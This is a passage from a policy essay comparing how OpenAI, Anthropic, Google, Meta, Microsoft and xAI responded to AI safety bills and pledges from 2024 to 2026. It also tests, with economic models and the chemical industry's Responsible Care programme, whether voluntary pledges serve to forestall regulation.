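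So Anthropic was asking the state to enforce companies' promises, but objecting to the state writing better ones for them. On this evidence, Premise 4 is false of Anthropic. But the proposal was weak against the worst outcomes, because liability can't do much to deter a company from causing damage that exceeds everything it owns, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

Legislators made many of the changes, including removing a planned state agency. They kept the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom in a letter signed by Dario Amodei that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so calling Anthropic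 a supporter overstates its position.

Amodei agreed with Kwon that such risks might in theory be a matter for the federal government. But he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time", because serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. The two companies held nearly the same view of federal expertise but reached opposite conclusions on the same day. Much of the difference was in how long each was willing to wait for Congress, and Amodei had less reason to wait if he expected serious danger within three years.

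Musk's endorsement is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the industry was united against enforcement, because the bill would have applied to xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model. But according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, xAI later complied with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in cursory terms, despite Musk's frequent statements about existential risk. Musk may have wanted a law that bound his rivals, or he may have cared more about passing the law than about the paperwork needed to comply with it.

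The companies' positions on SB 1047 roughly matched how alarmed their leaders had sounded in public. Amodei and Musk leaned towards the bill, while Meta, whose chief executive Mark Zuckerberg has played down the danger, opposed it. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, since they opposed the bill even though Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement. Five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

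Some employees disagreed with their companies. Around 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). One of Wiener's reasons for wanting a law did not depend on distrusting the companies' current management. He told legislators that nobody knew "who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure for profit they would face.

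Trade groups made the most direct use of the pledges. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition urged assembly members to vote no. It argued for a national approach and said many of its members had signed the White House commitments for that reason. It also held that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, a view Anthropic did not share after a month of changes to the text. The companies' lobbyists were citing the commitments as a reason to reject a regulation, although the commitments were meant to last only until regulation replaced them.

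### OpenAI's offer to Washington

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy. Lehane (2025), then the company's vice-president of global affairs, put federal preemption first, meaning that federal law would override state law. Under the proposal, companies would give the government access to their models and knowledge, where appropriate, "in exchange for" relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

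The government would give participants classified intelligence about threats, help them get federal contracts, and protect the information they shared. Participants would also receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example, although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

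Lehane's proposal went well beyond the objection in Kwon's letter, which had argued that the rules should be federal. Lehane asked for the state rules to be removed and offered cooperation in their place, not binding federal rules. He proposed no penalty for a company that joined, received its protection from state law and later declined a test. This is probably the clearest statement of a preference for pledges over enforceable duties that any frontier developer published before 2026.

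OpenAI was, however, writing to a new administration that had rescinded Biden's order on AI and favoured a hands-off approach, so it may have asked only for what it thought it could get. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane wrote that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't". He did not explain who would hold them accountable, or how this would fit with a voluntary scheme.

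Google made a similar request that month, asking the government in its submission to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development" (quoted in TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*). But it also wanted a light federal framework, so its position was closer to Kwon's than to Lehane's.

Congress twice considered preempting state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Legislators later dropped a near-identical provision from the annual defence bill, according to Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from campaign groups. OpenAI, Google and Meta supported a federal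 moratorium in 2025, and Anthropic opposed it. A company that wanted federal rules instead of state ones had little reason to support the moratorium, which would have removed the state laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, but it lets them choose how to comply. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes steps that a developer can take to meet the Act's duties. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate that it is obeying the law, while one that refuses must persuade the regulator in some other way.

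OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with catastrophic risk. Meta refused to sign but remained subject to the Act.

These signatures are weak evidence that anyone wanted a binding law, because the law already existed. While legislators were still negotiating it, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against its rules for general-purpose models. Two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, persuaded the French and German governments to oppose those rules too. The signatures do show that most frontier developers thought they could tolerate duties of this kind once they could not avoid them. That makes it harder for the same companies to claim that similar duties in California would be unworkable.

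### OpenAI's request to California

Writing for OpenAI on 11 August 2025, Lehane (2025) told Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that the EU code already created requirements like many of those under discussion in California. He therefore asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU code), or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

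Lehane's proposal would create a safe harbour, in which meeting some other standard counts as obeying the law. Suppose a California law requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer then skips a test promised in its framework, of whether its new model can escape human control. Without a safe harbour, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Under Lehane's proposal, the state would have to treat the developer as compliant if it had an agreement with CAISI to test the model for hacking ability, even though CAISI may never have looked at the escape risk.

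Lehane's wording also made the protection depend on signing rather than performance. A company would qualify when it signed the code or entered into an agreement, and he did not say that it would lose the protection if it then neglected either one. OpenAI was already close to qualifying, since it had signed a memorandum with CAISI's predecessor a year before and had just announced that it would sign the code.

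The letter does not name SB 53, which was then before the legislature, but its proposal would have made that bill ineffective for any company with a CAISI agreement. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique published a few weeks later, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Two governments harmonise their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while each keeps the power to enforce its own. Lehane called his proposal harmonising, but it was substitution, because California would have accepted somebody else's scheme in place of its own power to act.

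A CAISI agreement is a particularly poor substitute. CAISI tests models mainly for threats to national security, may do so in secret, and cannot punish a company for the results. California could not enforce the agreement either. The same critique also dismisses the EU code as voluntary, which is less fair, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act that underlies the code, and a company that signed the code and ignored it could face serious consequences. But Californians would have had to rely on a foreign regulator to act, and the code leaves companies more room than SB 53 does to keep their safety documents from the public.

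Lehane's best argument, about expertise, was that federal bodies can carry out reviews that no state could, including tests that need sensitive information. This is true, and largely conceded in the critique. But SB 53 required companies to publish their precautions and follow them, and it required California only to check the paperwork and prosecute lies, not to test any models.

Cost was not much of an obstacle for OpenAI itself either. The day after the letter, OpenAI (2025) published a summary asking California to spare start-ups from rules meant for bigger companies. It said "Large firms can absorb those costs", and SB 53's main duties fall only on large firms.

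The safe harbour in California's SB 53 is much narrower than the one OpenAI had asked for. It adds two limits: it covers only incident reports, and a company that uses it must still meet the federal standard.

### SB 53 and New York

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It still preferred federal rules, but said that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had made the same argument the previous summer.

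The bill resembled what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Companies write their own frameworks and must keep to them. They have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Dempsey had proposed in place of 72 hours, and the whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors. The main part of Dempsey's plan that the bill leaves out is liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic gave up little by supporting a law so close to its own design, so the endorsement is weaker evidence of fear. It is still good evidence about premise 4, because Anthropic had asked in 2024 for its own promises to be enforced and supported enforcement when a legislature offered it.

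Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, with areas for improvement, after the legislature had passed it but before Newsom signed it. The statement could still have mattered, but a company that hoped to influence the result would have spoken sooner.

The large companies mostly let trade groups speak for them on New York's RAISE Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it. Tech:NYC, which represents those three and Microsoft, also opposed it, as did the AI Alliance, which includes Meta. Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, criticised the bill too. The bill lost its audit requirement during months of negotiation that featured "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The companies that pressed for the deletion have not been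 publicly identified.

A trade group's letter doesn't reliably show what each member thinks of a bill. The Nation (2024) reported that TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, when its members included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In those same weeks, Anthropic was negotiating amendments and becoming more favorable to the bill. A company that wants to defeat a bill without opposing it publicly can also leave the opposition to its association, so a member's silence doesn't show whether it agrees with the group's position.

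*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern would be expected if companies could block bills they disliked, but also if governors shared some of the companies' doubts, as Newsom apparently did when he warned in 2024 against chasing "a shiny object".

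### Political money

The companies' leaders and allies were also spending on elections. In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to oppose what its backers considered excessive AI regulation. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or harm candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. Leading the Future's founders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. Lehane was reportedly involved in setting it up.

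Meta created two super PACs of its own at about the same time, one for California and the other, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. It reportedly gave each tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future had announced at least five times that amount.

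Fines as small as SB 53's can't explain donations this large, so the donors must have expected something more costly from legislators. But they may not have been thinking mainly of safety laws, since states were considering hundreds of AI bills on subjects from chatbots to deepfakes.

The contributions differ in how far they count as company conduct. Meta and Anthropic contributed as companies. Brockman is an officer of OpenAI, and his donations are evidence of what he wants. They may also reflect OpenAI's views, since its head of global affairs helped too, but they aren't a corporate position as Kwon's letter was.

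### Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their models killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to cases in which a model helped someone make or use a biological or nuclear weapon. Safety laws exist to prevent these harms, and in 2024 Anthropic had wanted companies to be liable for them.

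A few weeks later the two companies were on the same side. Legislators announced the Illinois safety law, SB 315, on 13 May, and both companies supported it in the legislature, according to the Daily Herald. The House passed it with no votes against. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told Rewind 93.5 that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever".

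SB 315 contains most of what is in SB 53 and adds a yearly outside audit, so OpenAI backed a stricter law about nine months after it had tried to get around a milder one. By then, California and New York already had their laws, and a third that copied them would add little to OpenAI's burden apart from the audit. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Illinois legislators were aiming for a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, who preferred matching laws to differing ones. Even so, OpenAI could have asked for a bill without the audit, like New York's law, but it supported the bill with the audit included.

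The rest of the industry was less supportive. The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. When the bill passed the House, Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer requests for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft bill that would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents to CAISI and admit licensed auditors every six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million a day. A two-week breach could cost $14 million, which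 is small for a company with billions in revenue but fourteen times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

Obernolte had supported the bare moratorium of 2025, so he had conceded a lot. Trahan's office said that the state safety laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. Courts would probably read its preemption clause to cover more than the three state safety laws, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that let the auditors in and then ignored their advice. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

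A company's support for this draft is hard to interpret because the draft combines binding duties with preemption of state law, which earlier proposals kept separate. An executive could support it to get binding federal rules or to avoid California's. OpenAI's reaction is consistent with either motive. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. He wanted federal law to include independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, none of which he had asked for in March 2025. He also warned the states against "policy creep", meaning additions to the elements that California, New York and Illinois already had in common.

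On 10 June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). It also published its own proposal for such a law, with compulsory independent testing and a government power to block or delay the release of a dangerous model. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would start at 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The proposal went much further than Anthropic's letters of 2024, when the company thought the science was too immature for the state to judge a company's precautions in advance. It would also have bound Anthropic itself. Because Anthropic set such a demanding condition, it is difficult to read its interest in federal law as a way of escaping state law.

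The trade groups disagreed about the draft. TechNet cautiously welcomed it as a chance to set national rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. NetChoice complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Both groups had complained about state laws for years, but only NetChoice objected so plainly to the requirements that would replace them.

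### Positions company by company

"Unclear" in the table means that the company had no clear public position of its own. "Trade groups only" means that an association it belonged to opposed the measure, which doesn't show what the company itself wanted. The table ends with the House draft. OpenAI has moved further since then, and by September 2026 it was backing four California AI bills and asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

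| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | "Support If Amended", then benefits "likely" outweigh costs | "Oppose Unless Amended" | Opposed | Neutral, according to its lobbyist | Musk endorsed it |
| Preemption of state laws (2025) | Asked for it, in return for voluntary cooperation | Opposed | Asked for it, with a light federal framework | Supported | Lobbyists acting for it supported it | Unclear |
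| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| SB 53 (2025) | Against: asked for a safe harbour that would have emptied it | Endorsed | Unclear | Qualified approval after it passed the legislature | Unclear | Unclear |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Unclear at the time; praised it in July 2026 | Its policy chief criticised the bill | Trade groups only | Trade groups only | Trade groups only | Unclear |
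| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Supported | Trade groups only | Trade groups only | Unclear | Unclear |
| House draft (June 2026) | Welcomed many of its provisions | Opposed preemption without a "rigorous" federal law | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

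## Do companies sign pledges to keep laws away?

In August 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce cited the White House commitments as a reason to vote against SB 1047. A company that expects to use a pledge to argue against a law has a motive for signing it that is unrelated to safety. Forestalling a law means acting voluntarily to make it less likely or weaker. Economists have studied this since the 1990s, mostly in polluting industries. Their work is relevant to what AI companies believe because a company can want to forestall a law whether or not its leaders fear what they are building.

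### What a pledge is worth to a company

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a company that can agree with a regulator to cut its pollution and may face a compulsory law if it refuses. Suppose the law would cost the company $100 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing. Refusing to sign then costs $40 million on average. If signing removes the threat, any pledge that costs less than $40 million is worth signing.

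In symbols, the company signs if *V* < *p* × *L*, where *V* is the cost of the pledge, *p* the chance of the law and *L* the cost of the law. The harm the law is meant to prevent does not appear in the formula. An executive who thinks his product might kill millions and one who thinks it harmless will both sign a $30 million pledge if they both estimate *p* × *L* at more than that. The frightened executive may have other reasons to sign, but an observer who sees only the signature can't tell which of the two beliefs the signer holds.

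Segerson and Miceli found that a higher chance of a law generally leads to a stricter agreement. If the chance of a law in the example drops to 10 per cent, the company will pay no more than $10 million. And because breaking a pledge carries no penalty, a company that signed the $30 million pledge when the threat was serious can break it once the threat fades. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled non-binding agreements made while the polluter lobbies the legislature. He found that they never reach the level of protection that is best for society, though they can do better than the law.

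The formula assumes that the government drops the law in return, but governments made no such promise at the White House or in Seoul. If a pledge only cuts the chance of a law from 40 to 25 per cent, it saves the company $15 million on average. That makes it worth spending up to about $15 million on the pledge, or a little more if some of the same precautions would help the company comply with the law. So a company that signs only to prevent a law should want a cheap pledge when it gets no firm promise in exchange. The White House commitments were fairly cheap because they were vaguely worded and had no deadlines.

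A company can also take precautions before anyone asks it to. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) presents a model in which this leaves the government with less to gain from a law, so it puts less effort into passing one. Suppose the company spends $10 million and the chance of the law falls from 40 to 30 per cent. If the company refuses to go further, it has a 30 per cent chance of paying $100 million in total and a 70 per cent chance of paying only the $10 million, an average of $37 million. Without the early spending, the average would have been $40 million. The company will therefore reject an agreement costing $38 million in total that it would have accepted before.

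Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that a company that acts before the government makes the public worse off if the government then negotiates an agreement, because the company has weakened the threat behind the negotiation. If the government can only legislate, the public gains, because it keeps some precautions even when the law fails. Anthropic published its scaling policy eight months before the Seoul summit, which on this model would have slightly weakened the governments' bargaining position. In practice the policy probably helped them more than it hurt, by giving them a document to ask other companies to imitate. The model, which includes only one company, leaves out that possibility.

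When several companies are involved, each would prefer the others to make the effort. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies will still join, even though others benefit without joining. xAI's absence from the White House commitments fits this pattern, but dislike of the Biden administration could also explain it.

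### Persuading other people not to ask for a law

Legislators rarely act unless somebody presses them, and pressing them is expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law is not worth the expense.

Suppose a law would give campaigners cleaner air worth $50 million to them, but getting it passed would cost them $30 million. They would campaign, because they would end up $20 million better off. If the companies voluntarily provide half of the cleaner air, the law would add only $25 million worth, which is less than the cost of campaigning. The campaigners therefore don't campaign, and the $25 million worth of cleaner air leaves them $5 million better off than winning the law would have. The companies may be better off too, if half the clean-up costs them less than the law would.

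Forestalling a law is therefore not always bad for the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out the conditions under which everyone gains from it once the costs of politics are counted. But in this example, the campaigners gain only if the companies keep their word after the campaign has disbanded. Otherwise the campaigners still have to find the $30 million, and they have lost time.

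Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. As membership rose, companies released less. This supports the theory, but members are also customers and neighbours, so companies may have been responding to them directly rather than to the threat of regulation.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested more directly whether a voluntary scheme changes people's minds about a law. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described something companies might do voluntarily and asked again. They varied how much the companies promised, for instance 30 or 70 per cent recycled content, and whether half or all of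 the industry took part. Fairly modest schemes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company joined.

Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of how voluntary schemes might affect political outcomes. The side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases without a scheme, 16 per cent when the whole industry joined a weak scheme, and 4 per cent when the whole industry joined a demanding one. The weak scheme therefore achieved about four-fifths of the demanding scheme's reduction. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

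A company that had read these results and wanted to prevent an AI law would look for a weak pledge with many signatories. The White House commitments fit that description fairly well. The Seoul text fits somewhat less well because its commitments were more demanding. But the experiments were about environmental rules. The researchers also asked the same people the same question twice, with a description of good corporate behavior in between, which may have hinted at the answer they expected. In a real campaign against a law, opponents would also point out the pledge's weaknesses.

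Voluntary action by companies can also increase support for a law requiring the same action. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) found this effect in two studies of announcements about practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, though it depended on people's politics. One possible explanation is that a company's announcement draws attention to a problem and makes people think it needs regulation. Senator Wiener used the AI pledges to argue for his bill, saying it would only require companies to do what they had promised.

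Outside the laboratory, voluntary agreements have sometimes replaced planned laws. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements on global warming led several developed countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other rules. They add that governments were increasingly reluctant to impose such measures for fear of harming production and jobs, so some of those taxes might well have failed even without the agreements.

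### Responsible Care

The best-studied safety pledge without penalties comes from the chemical industry. The industry's public standing collapsed in the 1980s, above all after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 its American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required companies to adopt it as a condition of membership. The association was founded in the nineteenth century to protect its members from harmful regulation.

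Responsible Care resembled the Seoul commitments in several ways. It had over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A company could satisfy the code on pollution by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

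King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether self-regulation worked. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants over ten years without relying on voluntary disclosure, although the companies still supplied the figures. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

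Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, though King and Lenox warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported emissions more cautiously or accurately. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have pointed to great progress while its programme contributed little to it.

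In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that those owned by companies in Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of the average decline. They tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join, partly by using trade association membership before Responsible Care existed to predict which companies would take part.

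Not all voluntary programmes perform this badly. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find such programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or harmful. King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a nuclear industry scheme that another scholar judged highly successful. That scheme had few members, who hardly competed with one another, and was backed by a government regulator that could inspect a plant and order it to shut down. Responsible Care later moved some way in this direction when, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005.

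This research measures what pledges achieved and only indirectly explains why companies signed them. But King and Lenox suggest that heavy polluters may have signed up because a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike. The same could happen in AI. OpenAI and Apple could both call themselves White House signatories, although they had the highest and lowest scores in Wang's study. AI developers also don't have to file anything like the emissions reports that helped King and Lenox tell chemical companies apart.

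### Do the AI pledges follow the pattern?

If companies made the AI pledges to head off laws, we would expect the pledges to appear when a law was threatened and to weaken when the threat receded. We would also expect companies to have offered them in exchange for relief from law. The table lists the main dates and the legal threat at each one.

| Date | What companies did | Threat of law | Fits forestalling? |
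|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven signed the White House commitments | Schumer was planning a federal bill and the EU was negotiating its AI Act | Yes |
| May 2024 | Sixteen signed the Seoul commitments | California's legislature was considering SB 1047 | Yes |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing by the US government | SB 1047 was close to reaching Newsom | Yes for OpenAI, less so for Anthropic |
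| February 2025 | Several published safety frameworks and four more joined the Seoul commitments | Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had rescinded Biden's order | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a risky model | The new administration favoured a hands-off approach | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | SB 53 was in force, but Congress had passed no equivalent | Partly |
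| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing by CAISI | Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the administration | Yes |

The timing of the signatures fits the theory that companies sign pledges to keep laws away, but this is weak evidence because some legislature was nearly always considering an AI bill from 2023 onwards, so almost any date would have fitted. Public alarm about AI could also have prompted the bills and the pledges independently. And governments chose most of the dates. The White House asked for the 2023 commitments, and the British and South Korean governments announced the 2024 ones to open a summit. Vidovic and colleagues note that policymakers like voluntary programmes because these programmes do not need an act of Congress, which was certainly true of the Biden administration in July 2023.

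Companies have not always weakened their pledges when the threat of law receded. In February 2025 they had a good opportunity to abandon the Seoul commitments, because SB 1047 had failed and the new president was hostile to regulation. Yet all the main American developers had published a safety framework by the end of that year. Some of the frameworks were thin, and a company might have feared embarrassment at the Paris summit more than any law. Still, a company that cared only about American legislation had little reason to publish one.

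Anthropic's retreat in 2026 also fits the theory poorly. The company cited slow government action as one of its reasons, as the theory would predict. But in the same month it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A company that had kept its promise only while a law was threatened would hardly spend money to make that law more likely. Competition explains the retreat better, and it may also explain OpenAI's April 2025 clause, since it applies only when a rival has released something dangerous.

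The evidence of an exchange is much stronger, at least for one company. In 2025, OpenAI offered in writing to cooperate in return for relief from state law, so an observer doesn't have to infer its motive from dates. The White House and Seoul texts contain no such offer.

Asking for something in return is not unusual or necessarily sinister. A voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of some other permits (Innes and Sam, 2008). But those companies still had to obey pollution law, whereas OpenAI wanted participation to replace state law on frontier safety.

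If companies signed the pledges to stop legislation entirely, the pledges failed in the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047 thirteen months after the White House announcement, and three states had enacted frontier safety laws by the end of July 2026. Companies have kept making voluntary agreements since then, including the September 2026 accord. These agreements can't prevent state laws that already exist, so a company that still hopes to prevent legislation must be thinking mainly of federal law or stricter state laws.

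### Pledges as a first draft of law

A more charitable account of the same history is that nobody in 2023 knew how to write a good law about catastrophic risk from AI, and that companies tried precautions voluntarily, learned which ones they could describe and carry out, and gave legislators something to copy.

Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary practice that became law. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, when no government required one. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar documents. Two months later, in its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic proposed that the state enforce such documents. SB 53 then made the practice a legal duty for large developers, and New York and Illinois followed. The California Legislature cited the companies' existing frameworks as part of its reasoning.

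In Europe the law came first. The AI Act left open how developers should reduce serious risks, and the Code of Practice filled part of that gap with safety frameworks. Such frameworks had begun as one company's voluntary policy, but they could now help a developer show that it was obeying the law.

California's SB 53 requires the kind of safety documentation that companies had already developed, but it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop when a company can't keep a model's risk below its threshold. Companies can still choose whether to make that promise.

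This makes the two accounts harder to separate, because forestalling a law includes weakening it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let a court judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a year later signed a bill that lets companies set their own standards. The pledges may have contributed by giving him a milder approach to adopt, or they may have mattered little, since he had his own doubts about SB 1047 and many companies had lobbied him against it.

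The economic models are of limited help with this question. In most of them, a law either passes or doesn't. Fleckinger and Glachant consider a version in which the government's effort changes how strict the law is rather than whether it passes, and they find that early action by a company then leaves the public neither better nor worse off. But they do not consider a company that writes the rules the legislature later adopts. Such a company could gain a good deal by acting early, even if it fully expected a law.

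### How to tell the accounts apart

One good way to test why a company made a promise is to see how it responds when a legislator turns that promise into a bill. A company that meant the promise as a step towards law should support the bill or at least tolerate it, while one that meant to avoid a law should resist even a bill that adds little. SB 53 was close to such a bill. Anthropic endorsed it and had asked for something similar a year earlier, which fits the account of pledges as first drafts of law. OpenAI asked for a safe harbour that would have left the bill with little effect, which fits the account of pledges as a way to forestall law. The other large developers took no clear public position before the bill passed the legislature, so their motives can't be judged this way.

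OpenAI's support for the Illinois law in 2026 doesn't show what it wanted in 2025. It might have changed its mind, or it might have tried to forestall laws, failed, and decided that three similar laws were better than three different ones. The pledges it signed earlier are even harder to interpret, because in 2023 no legislator had yet proposed a bill with the same content.

A pledge's design gives some further evidence of why companies signed it. To copy a pledge into law, legislators need exact wording and some record of how well it worked. If Malhotra and colleagues are right, a pledge can forestall a law as long as every company signs it and the public hears about it. The Seoul duty to publish a framework produced documents that a legislature could use, while the White House promise to "work toward" sharing information produced very little. The secret testing framework of August 2026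 gives state legislators nothing to copy, but the White House decided to withhold it, so its secrecy is not evidence of what the companies wanted.

What companies do after a law passes may also suggest why they made pledges. A company that pledged only to prevent a law has little reason to do more than the law requires once it passes. xAI's "barebones" framework under SB 53 looks like this legal minimum. Anthropic still publishes a scaling policy that goes beyond its separate compliance document, although it might be doing so to attract staff and customers.

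A single company may also have had both motives. The researchers who drafted a safety framework may have hoped it would become law, while the company's lobbyists may have cited it as proof that no law was needed. Internal documents could show which group persuaded the chief executive to sign. A memo estimating SB 1047's chances of becoming law with and without the Seoul commitments would be better evidence than any comparison of dates, and lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI might make such a memo public.

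## Would a company that fears catastrophe want to be bound by law?

Premise 3 of the argument is that a leader who saw a serious chance of catastrophe would want the promised safety measures enforced. This holds only under certain conditions, though it seems like common sense. A small model with two companies is enough to show what those conditions are.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies are racing to build the same kind of AI. Each can make a safety effort, such as several extra months of testing, that costs it *c* and cuts the chance of a catastrophe by *d*. A catastrophe would cost each company *L*, whichever one caused it. Let *L* be 100, *c* be 3 and *d* be 0.02, or two percentage points.

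A company that makes the effort alone pays 3 and reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 2 (0.02 × 100), so it ends up 1 worse off. Its rival gets the same benefit of 2 without paying. If both make the effort, the chance of catastrophe falls by four percentage points, which is worth 4 to each company. Each pays 3, so each gains 1. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with neither making the effort.

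| | Rival makes the effort | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company makes the effort | +1 | −1 |
| Company does not | +2 | 0 |

Each company gains 1 by skipping the effort, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had made the effort. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

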